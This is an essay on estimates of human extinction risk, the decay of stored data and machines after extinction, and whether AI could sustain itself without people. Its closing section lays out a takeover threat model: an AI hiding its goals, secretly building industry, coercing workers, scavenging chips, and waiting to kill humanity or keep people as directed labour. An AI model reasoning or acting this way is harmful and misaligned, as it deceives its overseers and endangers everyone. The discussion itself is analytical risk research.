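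Most estimates of the extinction risk from human-made causes come from asking people. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Toby Ord gave his own judgements in *The Precipice*. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, describes one from December 2024 that AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

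The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to make forecasts and try to change each other's minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a newer Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answered the same questions over several rounds.

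| Estimate | Method and sample | Outcome asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Informal survey of conference participants | Human extinction before 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | One researcher's judgement | Existential catastrophe within about a century | 1 in 6 overall; 1 in 10 from AI; 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics |
| Tournament, 2022 | Four months of forecasting and debate; 80 superforecasters, 89 experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | Superforecasters: 1% overall, 0.38% from AI. Experts: 6% overall, 3% from AI |
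| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Survey of AI researchers; 1,321 answers to this question | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI; no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Survey of AI researchers; 1,580 people in the analysis | Same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Three rounds; 272 AI experts | A catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks |

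Only the Oxford survey and the tournament had a question about extinction by itself, and the tournament's definition of extinction included a world with 4,000 survivors. The Delphi result is not evidence about extinction, because a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 a century equals about 0.18 percent a year if the risk is constant (1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0018), roughly 1,600 times the limit for natural causes. But his figure also includes permanent collapse and disempowerment. If his whole 1 in 10 for AI came from takeovers, and a takeover had Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction from AI would be 1 in 40. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* describes Ord's estimate as a chance of extinction and calls it 16 times as high as the superforecasters', but some of that difference comes from the definitions.

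Differences in timescale cause similar confusion. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A steady 10 percent risk per decade would compound to about 65 percent over a century, far above Ord's figure. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these three estimates would be meaningless because their timescales and assumptions differ.

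### The question changes the answer

Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People may associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, and the examples they saw may also have influenced them. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities or already had firm views. But even a tenfold effect would exceed the gap between the experts' 6 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent.

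AI researchers' answers also depend on the wording. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the phrasing. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they said 2098. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, so these answers are hard to reconcile. If a change of wording can move an answer by 56 years, the difference between a 5 and a 10 percent chance of disaster should not carry much weight.

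### Who answers, and who doesn't

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take the 2024 survey, and about a tenth replied. If everyone else had put the risk at zero, the average would have been below 2 percent. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't reply. The average could also be too low. Portfolio reports that the survey probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts used to find participants.

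Other samples are much less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the event. People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. The interviewers approached people through their own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree.

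The tournament also had a selection problem. About 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which extinction risk is a prominent concern. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect who joined and who stayed, rather than what experts in general know.

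A larger sample doesn't help if its members share the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave answers of about 10 percent to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about these surveys, so their answers are not 241 new pieces of evidence.

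### Forecasts that nobody can score

A weather forecaster can check hundreds of forecasts of a 30 percent chance of rain, each within a day. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Humanity's survival to 2100 would barely favour either group's estimates, since the superforecasters gave it a 99 percent chance and the experts 94 percent. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) gave slow feedback as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly.

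The tournament used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which participants earned more if they correctly predicted what the other participants would say. Those who did best at this also tended to give lower estimates. According to a summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the experts' median for extinction from AI was 3 percent, compared with 0.24 percent for the top-scoring fifth. But that fifth was only five people, and predicting other people's opinions is different from predicting the future. The superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting one another, possibly because many of them already knew each other.

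By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against real events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that people's accuracy had no clear connection with their views on extinction. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' timetable for AI, but it is weaker evidence about whether very capable AI would kill people.

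Very small estimates are also hard to trust because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning could easily be greater than the estimate itself, as with the collider arguments. One example is the superforecasters' estimate of a 1 in a million chance that AI causes extinction by 2030.

### Why the tournament's two groups did not converge

The participants debated for four months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, and hardly anyone changed their mind. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. In a later survey, participants estimated the risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times as high. The groups also disagreed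 about whether such an AI would kill everyone, for example whether it would pursue people in remote places.

The format didn't help. Former participants recalled anonymous teammates, hastily written notes, and waits of a week or more for replies, by which time one participant had forgotten the argument. Better conversation may not produce agreement either. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

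Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the worried group was wrong, because a person could reasonably expect little danger this year and a great deal once AI systems become much more capable.

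### Thorstad's criticisms of Ord

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics were too high. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000, even though he found no convincing way for it to kill everyone. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Thorstad thought a figure that high needed a detailed argument about who would cause such a disaster and how the disease would get past the obstacles to killing everyone. He also noticed that the highest estimates go to the dangers that are hardest to examine.

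The criticism is strong for pandemics, because no published account explains how a disease would reach every isolated group and leave no survivors. The superforecasters' figure was 0.01 percent, more than 300 times lower than Ord's, though for a narrower outcome. Funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the institute asked the question only in a survey afterwards, and the superforecasters had less opportunity to debate this figure than their others. Such secrecy makes sense, but it stops outsiders from checking whether a high estimate has a good argument behind it. Ord could reply that new technologies are hard to examine because they are new, and that this doesn't make them safe. He also offered his numbers only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

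### What the numbers are still good for

The estimates can help people decide what to work on, even if nobody knows which is right. The superforecasters thought AI about 90 times as likely as natural disasters, other than disease, to cause extinction by 2100. Ord also ranked AI higher, by a factor of 1,000. The order of the human-made causes is less certain. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen, while Ord ranked the pathogen higher. Ord's ranking seems to fit the evidence better, because even the worst modelled nuclear winter leaves far more than 5,000 people alive.

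A very uncertain probability can also be high enough to act on. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI by 8.2 billion people gives about 31 million expected deaths. Kent made the same kind of calculation for the RHIC collider. The tournament's two groups disagreed about the size of the risk, but both said they would spend the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters on AI.

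A higher estimate doesn't always make prevention more valuable, as Thorstad showed in another paper from 2023. Suppose the risk stays at 1 in 6 every century. Humanity would then survive five more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six. At a constant risk of 1 in 600, removing this century's risk would also add one century, from 599 to 600. Preventing extinction now secures a very long future only if the risk later becomes much smaller. Ord thinks it can, but none of the surveys in the table included a question about whether it will.

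Many people who disagree about the probability of extinction agree on a policy goal. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a worldwide priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no percentage, so people who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many leading AI researchers did. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

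## What would happen to stored data once nobody maintained it?

The fate of human data is easier to predict than extinction, because engineers have seen many drives, buildings and power grids fail. The simplest case is a disease that kills everyone at about the same time and leaves buildings standing.

Much of the world's data is in data centres. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 report by the state legislature's research staff, describes a typical one as a large, warehouse-like industrial building full of servers, storage drives and network equipment. A small centre needs 5 to 20 megawatts of electricity and a larger one 100 or more, partly for cooling. Technicians, electricians and network engineers keep the centres working.

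### The first week

Power stations would run for a while without people. In *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, a reply to a reader of the American column The Straight Dope, a power engineer called Una estimated how long each type would last. Coal plants need an operator to deal with a critical alarm every one to three hours, so many would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines would probably lose pressure in one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days or a week, and hydroelectric plants for days or weeks.

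The grid would fail before the most durable power plants did, because each plant that shuts down upsets the balance between supply and demand and can cause others to disconnect. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicted that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day. Both estimates are informed guesses, and Una's dates from when coal supplied half of American electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth, and some gas plants need little attention, so the grid might last somewhat longer.

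Data centres could help bring down the power grid. *Large Load Risk*, from the grid reliability organisation Texas RE, describes a fault on one transmission line on 22 July 2026, after which many data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power. The grid suddenly lost about 3,000 megawatts of demand, its frequency jumped across eastern North America, and control systems took longer than usual to bring the frequency back to normal.

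When the grid fails, batteries power the computers until the generators start. The batteries last between one and 30 minutes, and five minutes is now a common choice, according to *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, a consultancy's white paper. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) notes that most data centres then rely on diesel. The institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, the trade magazine Mission Critical reported. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end of the fuel supply at 96 hours.

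Some generators would break down before they ran out of fuel. *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020) analysed operating records for the US Department of Energy and found that a well-maintained generator has an 80 percent chance of running for two weeks, while a poorly maintained one has the same chance of running for only 12 hours. If breakdowns come at a steady rate, the chance of running for 96 hours is about 94 percent for a well-maintained generator and 17 percent for a poorly maintained one. Many data centres have spare generators, so fuel would usually be the limit. The fuel would last longer if the computers had less to do once their users were gone, but most data centres would probably be off within about a week.

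If the cooling failed first, the computers would stop sooner. In the most densely packed halls, cooling water warms within seconds of an interruption, according to Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the example of a 25-kilogram unit in space that produces 5 kilowatts and can't shed the heat. It would warm by 0.4 °C a second and use up a 25 °C safety margin in about a minute. On Earth the air and the building absorb some heat, which slows the warming, but Lin, Zhang and VanGilder warn in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* that crowded racks and enclosed aisles can reduce this effect.

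Overheating would probably destroy little stored data. Servers usually switch themselves off when their processors pass 95 °C, according to *Runtime data center temperature prediction using Grammatical Evolution techniques* (2022), and then they produce no more heat. Anything in working memory would be lost within seconds or minutes, but the drives would keep their contents.

### Damp and fire

Once a data centre lost power, the temperature and humidity inside would increasingly follow the weather. Drives last much longer if they stay cool and dry, but few data centres can keep them that way for long without power, according to the New Scientist article *Digital doomsday* (2010). Many data centres are in ordinary buildings, and some are in places prone to floods or earthquakes.

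Water would do most of the damage. *20 things that happen to the planet when humans aren't around* (Tolomia, 2026), a popular article for Quartz, describes how leaves block the roof drains of a tall building, water pools and soaks through the roof, and the steel inside the concrete rusts, expands and cracks it. The article gives 10 to 20 years for serious structural damage and a century or more for most steel-framed towers to fall. It cites little evidence for those times, though some of Detroit's skyscrapers had collapsed ceilings and rusted structures after standing empty for two or three decades. Data centres are usually lower and simpler than skyscrapers, but their drives would be at risk once the roof started to leak over the racks, which could be decades before the walls fell.

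Fire could destroy a data centre much earlier. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. Batteries would be less dangerous once they had run down, but lightning and wildfires would continue, with nobody to put out the fires.

### Charge leaking from flash memory

Phones, memory cards and solid-state drives use flash memory, which stores data as electric charge trapped in microscopic cells. Many cells now hold three or four bits each, so the drive has to distinguish 8 or 16 levels of charge. The charge slowly leaks away, and when it drifts from one level to the next, the drive reads the wrong bits. Error-correcting codes can fix these mistakes until there are too many.

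Dell's *Data Retention Occur with SSD or Nvme Drives* explains that a drive with power can restore the charge in its cells. Flash keeps its data indefinitely if it is rewritten often enough, according to Solidigm's *App note SSD Data retention*, but nothing would rewrite it after a blackout.

JEDEC, an industry standards body, sets the minimum time that a solid-state drive must keep its data without power. According to VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power*, the minimum is one year at 30 °C for consumer drives and three months at 40 °C for drives used in data centres. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* warns customers that data may be lost after those three months.

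But these are minimums for worn-out drives. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that a drive must meet them after its owner has written as much data as the manufacturer rated it for, and worn cells leak charge faster. Even then, at most 3 percent of drives may fail, and a consumer drive may have at most one unrecoverable error per 10¹⁵ bits, or about one in every 125 terabytes. Nearly all the data must therefore still be readable at the end of the year. The standard doesn't specify when it would be gone.

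Each 5 °C rise in temperature roughly halves how long an unpowered SSD keeps its data, according to eTeknix's *SSDs Can Lose Data After a Week Without Power*, whose headline describes a worst case. In Curtiss-Wright's *The Effects of Extended Temperatures on Flash Endurance and Data Retention*, a consumer drive that must keep data for a year at 30 °C need keep it for only 500 hours at 52 °C and 96 hours at 66 °C, which fits that rule well. The rule gives about 16 years at 10 °C, but that figure is extrapolated rather than measured.

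Drives in better condition last longer. *Data Retention*, a manufacturer's technical note, claims that a new drive can typically keep its data for up to five years without power. The blogger inphobia, in *how long will a powered off ssd retain it's data*, found no losses on 20 Intel data-centre drives left unpowered for just over a year. The test was small and informal, but it supports treating the three-month figure as a minimum. The data on most phones and solid-state drives would probably last for years, and in cool places perhaps for a few decades.

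### Magnetic grains on disks and tape

Hard disks still hold most of the data in large data centres. The surface of a disk is covered in tiny magnetic grains, and the magnetism of each grain points in one of two opposite directions. A group of grains stores one bit. To flip, a grain has to get over an energy barrier, E, and random jostling from heat occasionally pushes it over. The average time before that happens is:

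t = t₀ exp(E/kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The constant t₀ is roughly the time between attempts, about a billionth of a second. The ratio E/kT is the barrier divided by the typical energy of the jostling.

If the ratio is 40, exp(40) is about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, so t is about 240 million seconds, or 7 years. That would make a poor disk, because about 1 grain in 1,000 would flip within three days. If the ratio is 60, t is about 3.6 billion years. Makers aim for a ratio of around 60 or more, partly because the grains aren't all the same size and the smallest flip first.

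Ordinary warmth hardly threatens a disk like that. A ratio of 60 at 20 °C falls to about 53 at 60 °C, which still gives a few million years. In a fire at 600 °C, however, it falls to about 20, and the average grain flips in half a second. (A real disk would lose its data even faster, because heat also weakens the magnetism itself.)

On a well-made hard disk, the mechanical and electronic parts would fail long before the magnetic pattern faded by itself. Lubricants dry out, bearings seize, circuit boards corrode, and the heads that read the disk can stick to its surface. These failures wouldn't erase the data, but corrosion of the magnetic layer would. A coating only a few nanometres thick protects that layer, and most disks have a small air hole that eventually lets damp in.

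The only long-term evidence comes from old machines. A trustee of a British computing museum recovered everything from a disk that had been off since the early 1980s, according to Gizmodo's *Imagining The Fate Of Data After The Apocalypse*, a 2010 summary of the New Scientist article. That disk held only 456 megabytes, and modern disks can hold tens of thousands of times as much. Each bit on a modern disk therefore takes up far less space, so a speck of corrosion destroys many more bits.

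Tape also stores data in magnetic particles, but a plastic glue holds them to a flexible film. The glue absorbs water from the air and breaks down, so old tape can become sticky or shed its coating. Some old tapes are still readable, though. According to Gizmodo, a team at a NASA centre spent months recovering high-resolution images from well-stored 1960s tapes, with help from a retired engineer who knew the original equipment. In December 2025 specialists read a 1970s tape of the Unix operating system that had been forgotten at the University of Utah, and found only two blocks with errors. These successes don't show how a typical tape would fare, since people rarely publicise the tapes they couldn't read.

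### Optical discs

A factory-made CD or DVD stores data as tiny pits in plastic, and a thin layer of metal behind them reflects the player's laser. If air and moisture get through the lacquer or glue, the metal corrodes and a player can no longer read the disc. But the pits are part of the plastic, so someone with good equipment might still see them. Recordable discs store data only as marks in a layer of dye, which fades with heat and light.

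Estimates of how long discs last differ widely. Holburn (2010), in *Digital doomsday*, copied a New Scientist chart to an Australian mailing list. The chart gives 7 years for rewritable discs, 26 for most others and 100 for special gold ones. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, gives about 100 years for an ordinary DVD. Neither source gives the storage temperature or humidity, which could account for much of the difference.

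| Medium | Time without power | Conditions | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn consumer flash drive | At least 1 year | 30 °C | Industry standard | VAST Data |
| Worn data-centre flash drive | At least 3 months | 40 °C | Industry standard | VAST Data |
| New flash drive | Up to 5 years | Not given | Maker's claim | *Data Retention* |
| 20 data-centre flash drives | No loss after just over 1 year | Not given | Informal test | inphobia |
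| Hard disk from the early 1980s | Fully readable after almost 30 years | Not given | One recovery | Gizmodo |
| Modern hard disk | Unknown | Not given | Magazine chart | Holburn |
| Magnetic tape | About 20 years | Not given | Magazine chart | Holburn |
| Rewritable CD or DVD | 7 years | Not given | Magazine chart | Holburn |
| Most other CDs and DVDs | 26 years | Not given | Magazine chart | Holburn |
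| Gold recordable CD | 100 years | Not given | Magazine chart | Holburn |

The flash figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the standard sets how long almost everything must stay readable, while the magazine's figures look more like typical lifetimes.

### How much do extra copies help?

People have made billions of copies of popular songs and phone software, so it might seem that some copy would last almost forever. Suppose that each copy has a half-life of 10 years, that copies fail independently, and that nobody repairs them. Half would be gone after 10 years and three quarters after 20. With N copies and a half-life of h, the expected time until the last one fails is:

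T = (h / ln 2) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

The first term in the brackets is for the last copy, which lasts 14.4 years on average after the others have failed. The 1/2 is for the stage with two copies left, when the next failure takes half as long on average, and the remaining terms cover the earlier stages in the same way. Making a thousand times as many copies therefore adds only about a century. The last of 1,000 copies should fail after about 108 years, the last of a million after about 208, and the last of a billion after about 307.

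Better storage helps far more than making more copies. Ten copies with a half-life of 200 years would last about 845 years, four times as long as a million ordinary ones. How long data survives therefore depends mostly on whether a few copies happen to be in unusually good places.

Archives today protect their data by replacing copies that fail. The Internet Archive, which saves web pages, keeps at least two copies of everything, according to the Long Now Foundation. If each copy had a half-life of 10 years and nobody replaced failures, the data would last about 22 years on average. If staff replaced each failed copy within about a week, the data would be lost only if the second copy failed during that week, which would happen after about 5,400 years on average. That is much longer than even a million copies would last without replacement.

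Some storage methods that work well with repair would do badly without it. To save space, large companies often split data into pieces instead of keeping several whole copies. Facebook has described a system that stores 14 pieces on different drives, any ten of which are enough to rebuild the data. The data is very safe as long as the company replaces lost pieces quickly. But if each piece had a half-life of 10 years and nobody replaced any, the data would be lost after about six years on average, when the fifth piece failed. A single whole copy with the same half-life would last more than twice as long on average.

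The calculations for independent copies are also too optimistic, because similar copies often fail together. In 2021 a fire at the French company OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg destroyed some customers' backups along with the originals, because both were on the same site. If 1,000 copies were in ten buildings, and each building lost all its copies at once, the last copy would be gone after about 42 years instead of 108. Even separate buildings may have the same kind of roof, model of drive and damp climate. Human extinction would also end repairs everywhere at once, which archives that rely on human upkeep can't plan around.

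### Where ordinary data might last longest

The Long Now Foundation expects most digital information to be lost within a few decades without constant maintenance. That is a reasonable estimate for flash drives and damp data centres, though nobody has tested it. Apart from media built to last for centuries, the media most likely to survive longer are hard disks, tapes and factory-made CDs and DVDs that happen to be somewhere cold and dry. Companies had sold about 200 billion CDs of all kinds by 2007, many of them in plastic cases, so a few are probably in very good conditions for preservation.

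One such place is the Atacama Desert in Chile, where observatories keep computers high in the mountains. It hardly ever rains there, so a leaking roof would do little harm, and the cold would slow the loss of charge from flash memory. Antarctica is colder still, but snow would gradually bury and crush many of the buildings.

Underground storage would also protect data from fire and weather, provided it stayed dry without pumps. Tolomia reports that New York's subway pumps out about 13 million gallons of water on an average day and would start to flood within about 36 hours of losing power. A deep salt mine is naturally much drier. One in Hutchinson, Kansas, holds films and computer tapes about 200 metres down, in air that stays at about 20 °C. If no water came down the shafts, some of those tapes might still be readable after a century or more, long after phones had lost the electric charge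 that stores their data.

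## Would machines keep running, and does the cause of extinction matter?

Data on a shelf decays, but a machine that kept running could copy its files onto new media before the old media failed. Few machines could do this for long without people.

### Machines that already work alone

Many small hydroelectric plants have no staff on site, and the river supplies their energy. But when a grid collapses, the turbines lose their load and speed up, so the controls shut off the water. Operators then usually have to restart them. A plant that kept supplying a small local network would stop when debris blocked its intake or a part wore out. In August 2009, at the Sayano-Shushenskaya plant in Siberia, worn bolts holding down a turbine cover gave way, and the water that burst out killed 75 people. The flood also cut power to the automatic controls, so workers had to close the dam's gates by hand.

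Solar panels have no moving parts, and most of those at a plant that opened in Lugano, Switzerland, in 1982 still gave roughly 80 percent or more of their original power after 35 years. The inverters, which turn the panels' output into usable current, often last only 10 to 15 years, and most home systems switch off when the grid fails so that they don't electrocute repair crews. Dirt can also stop a solar-powered machine, although rain would clean most panels on Earth. NASA's InSight lander made about 5,000 watt-hours a day when it reached Mars in 2018, but only about 500 by the spring of 2022 because dust had covered its panels, and it stopped communicating that December.

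Remote sensors tend to run out of battery. About 4,000 Argo floats drift through the oceans, and most dive to 2,000 metres and surface every ten days to send measurements to a satellite. A float lasts four or five years, so research agencies have to launch hundreds of new ones every year.

Satellites can still work decades after launch. The amateur-radio satellite OSCAR 7, launched in 1974, stopped working in 1981 when its battery short-circuited. In 2002 a listener heard it again. The short had apparently turned into a break in the circuit, so the solar panels could power the radio directly, and since then it has worked whenever it is in sunlight.

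The best-documented case is Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977 and runs on heat from decaying plutonium. It loses about 4 watts of power a year, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). Engineers have switched off seven of its ten instruments, in an order they agreed on years ago, according to Clarksville Online's *NASA Powers Down Voyager 1 Instrument to Extend Life of Interstellar Spacecraft* (2026). In September 2026 they swapped three devices for lower-power ones to avoid having to turn off another instrument as early as summer 2027.

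Voyager can handle some faults itself. In October 2026, one group of thrusters went offline and the backups came on automatically. NASA lost the signal for two days, and it came back before anyone had sent a command. From 14 November, the spacecraft's radio signal carried no data, and engineers were still looking for the cause on 27 November. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a similar fault in November 2023 took them until June 2024 to fix. The automatic response to a fault puts the spacecraft in a stable state, which gives engineers time to act. Without engineers, it might stay in that state until its power ran out.

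### What an AI system would need

An AI system needs much more equipment maintained than Voyager does. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that its data centres and power grid depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews and technicians. A language model might write instructions for refuelling a generator, but it couldn't do the refuelling itself. Without those workers, most of today's AI systems would probably stop within about a week.

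Even if the power and cooling somehow stayed on, the chips would wear out. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, according to a post from AI Impacts. If a sixth of those remaining failed each year, fewer than 3 percent would still work after 20 years. Chips might last longer if the AI ran them gently, but eventually it would need new ones.

New chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz used in making silicon. A hurricane flooded the town in September 2024 and stopped production, and people restarted it within weeks. After a similar flood, an AI without human help would need machines that could clear the roads, mend the power lines and reopen the mines.

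Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need the skills to do this, and people would have to have already built it enough robots and given it control of enough factories. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes an earlier milestone, "adequacy", at which machines can just barely produce something in an industry without people. She thinks no major industry has reached it. In farming, for example, tractors would sit idle without workers.

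### How good would the robots have to be?

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years. Lee thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that such a population would exist within 20 years. His median guess was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never exist at 10 to 20 percent.

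Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what limits robots. Cotra suspects it is mostly their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week costs too much to keep.

Durability matters even more if nobody is left to do repairs. Let L be the number of days a robot works before it wears out, and w the number of robot-days of labour needed to replace it, including the work in mines and parts factories. Then:

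share of all robot labour spent on replacing robots = w / L

An industrial base can maintain itself only if replacing a robot takes much less work than the robot does in its lifetime. To use invented figures, if a robot lasts 1,000 days and takes 200 robot-days to replace, the robots spend a fifth of their time replacing themselves and can spend the rest on power stations and chips. If a robot lasts 7 days and takes 10 robot-days to replace, their numbers shrink even if they do nothing but build replacements.

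Recent evidence partly supports each side. The Japanese company Fanuc has long run a factory where robots build other robots, unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time, but people bring in the parts and fix what breaks. In 2025 the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months, loading more than 90,000 metal parts. The forearm failed more often than any other part of the robots, as Lee would have predicted. The same year the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid that could change its own battery. In January 2026 Hyundai announced plans for its Atlas robots to sort parts from 2028 and move on to assembly around 2030. These are mostly companies' own claims, and none of these robots works without people nearby.

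The number of robots needed may matter as much as their quality. By one estimate, about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025. If shipments doubled every year and no robot ever broke, the total would pass a million in 2031 and 100 million in 2037. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots. If a small AI population could survive with a million robots, Cotra's forecast seems much less strange.

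Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on that work by then, because it is profitable, and that a clever enough system could learn the rest by trial and error. She may be right about the chip factories, but automating every obscure supplier behind them would be less profitable. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while a person on site does the rest, which would greatly increase productivity but leave a machine economy unable to survive without people.

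Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain of dependence, count the people in it, and track how the number changes.

### Killing people too early

An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would soon stop working too. RAND's team also required its imagined AI to be able to operate without people, because it would still have to pursue survivors after society began to collapse. The AI Impacts post calls an attack by an AI that still needs people a form of murder-suicide, and considers several ways around the problem. The AI could work out how to run the supply chain by itself, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could practise first, but people would notice a secret chip industry much more easily than a lie about the AI's goals. It could also force or persuade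 the necessary workers to help, but it would then have to control a great many people in many countries.

One reader complained that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so misses partial solutions. Scavenging is an obvious one. A server with eight AI chips needs about 10 kilowatts, which 125 ordinary solar panels could supply on average, with batteries for the night. Abandoned data centres would be full of spare chips. An AI that ran on 10,000 chips at a time and had a million in storage would have a hundred replacement sets, enough for 600 years if each set lasted six. In practice, stored chips would corrode, and the robots would probably wear out long before the chips did. But on the day of the attack, the AI would need only enough robots, power and parts to last until it had built a complete industry.

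No present system has that, so an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to wait before killing everyone. It might have to wait until the early 2030s on Cotra's forecast, or until the second half of the century on Lee's. It could take control of the world long before then and keep people alive as workers. Lee thinks an AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them.

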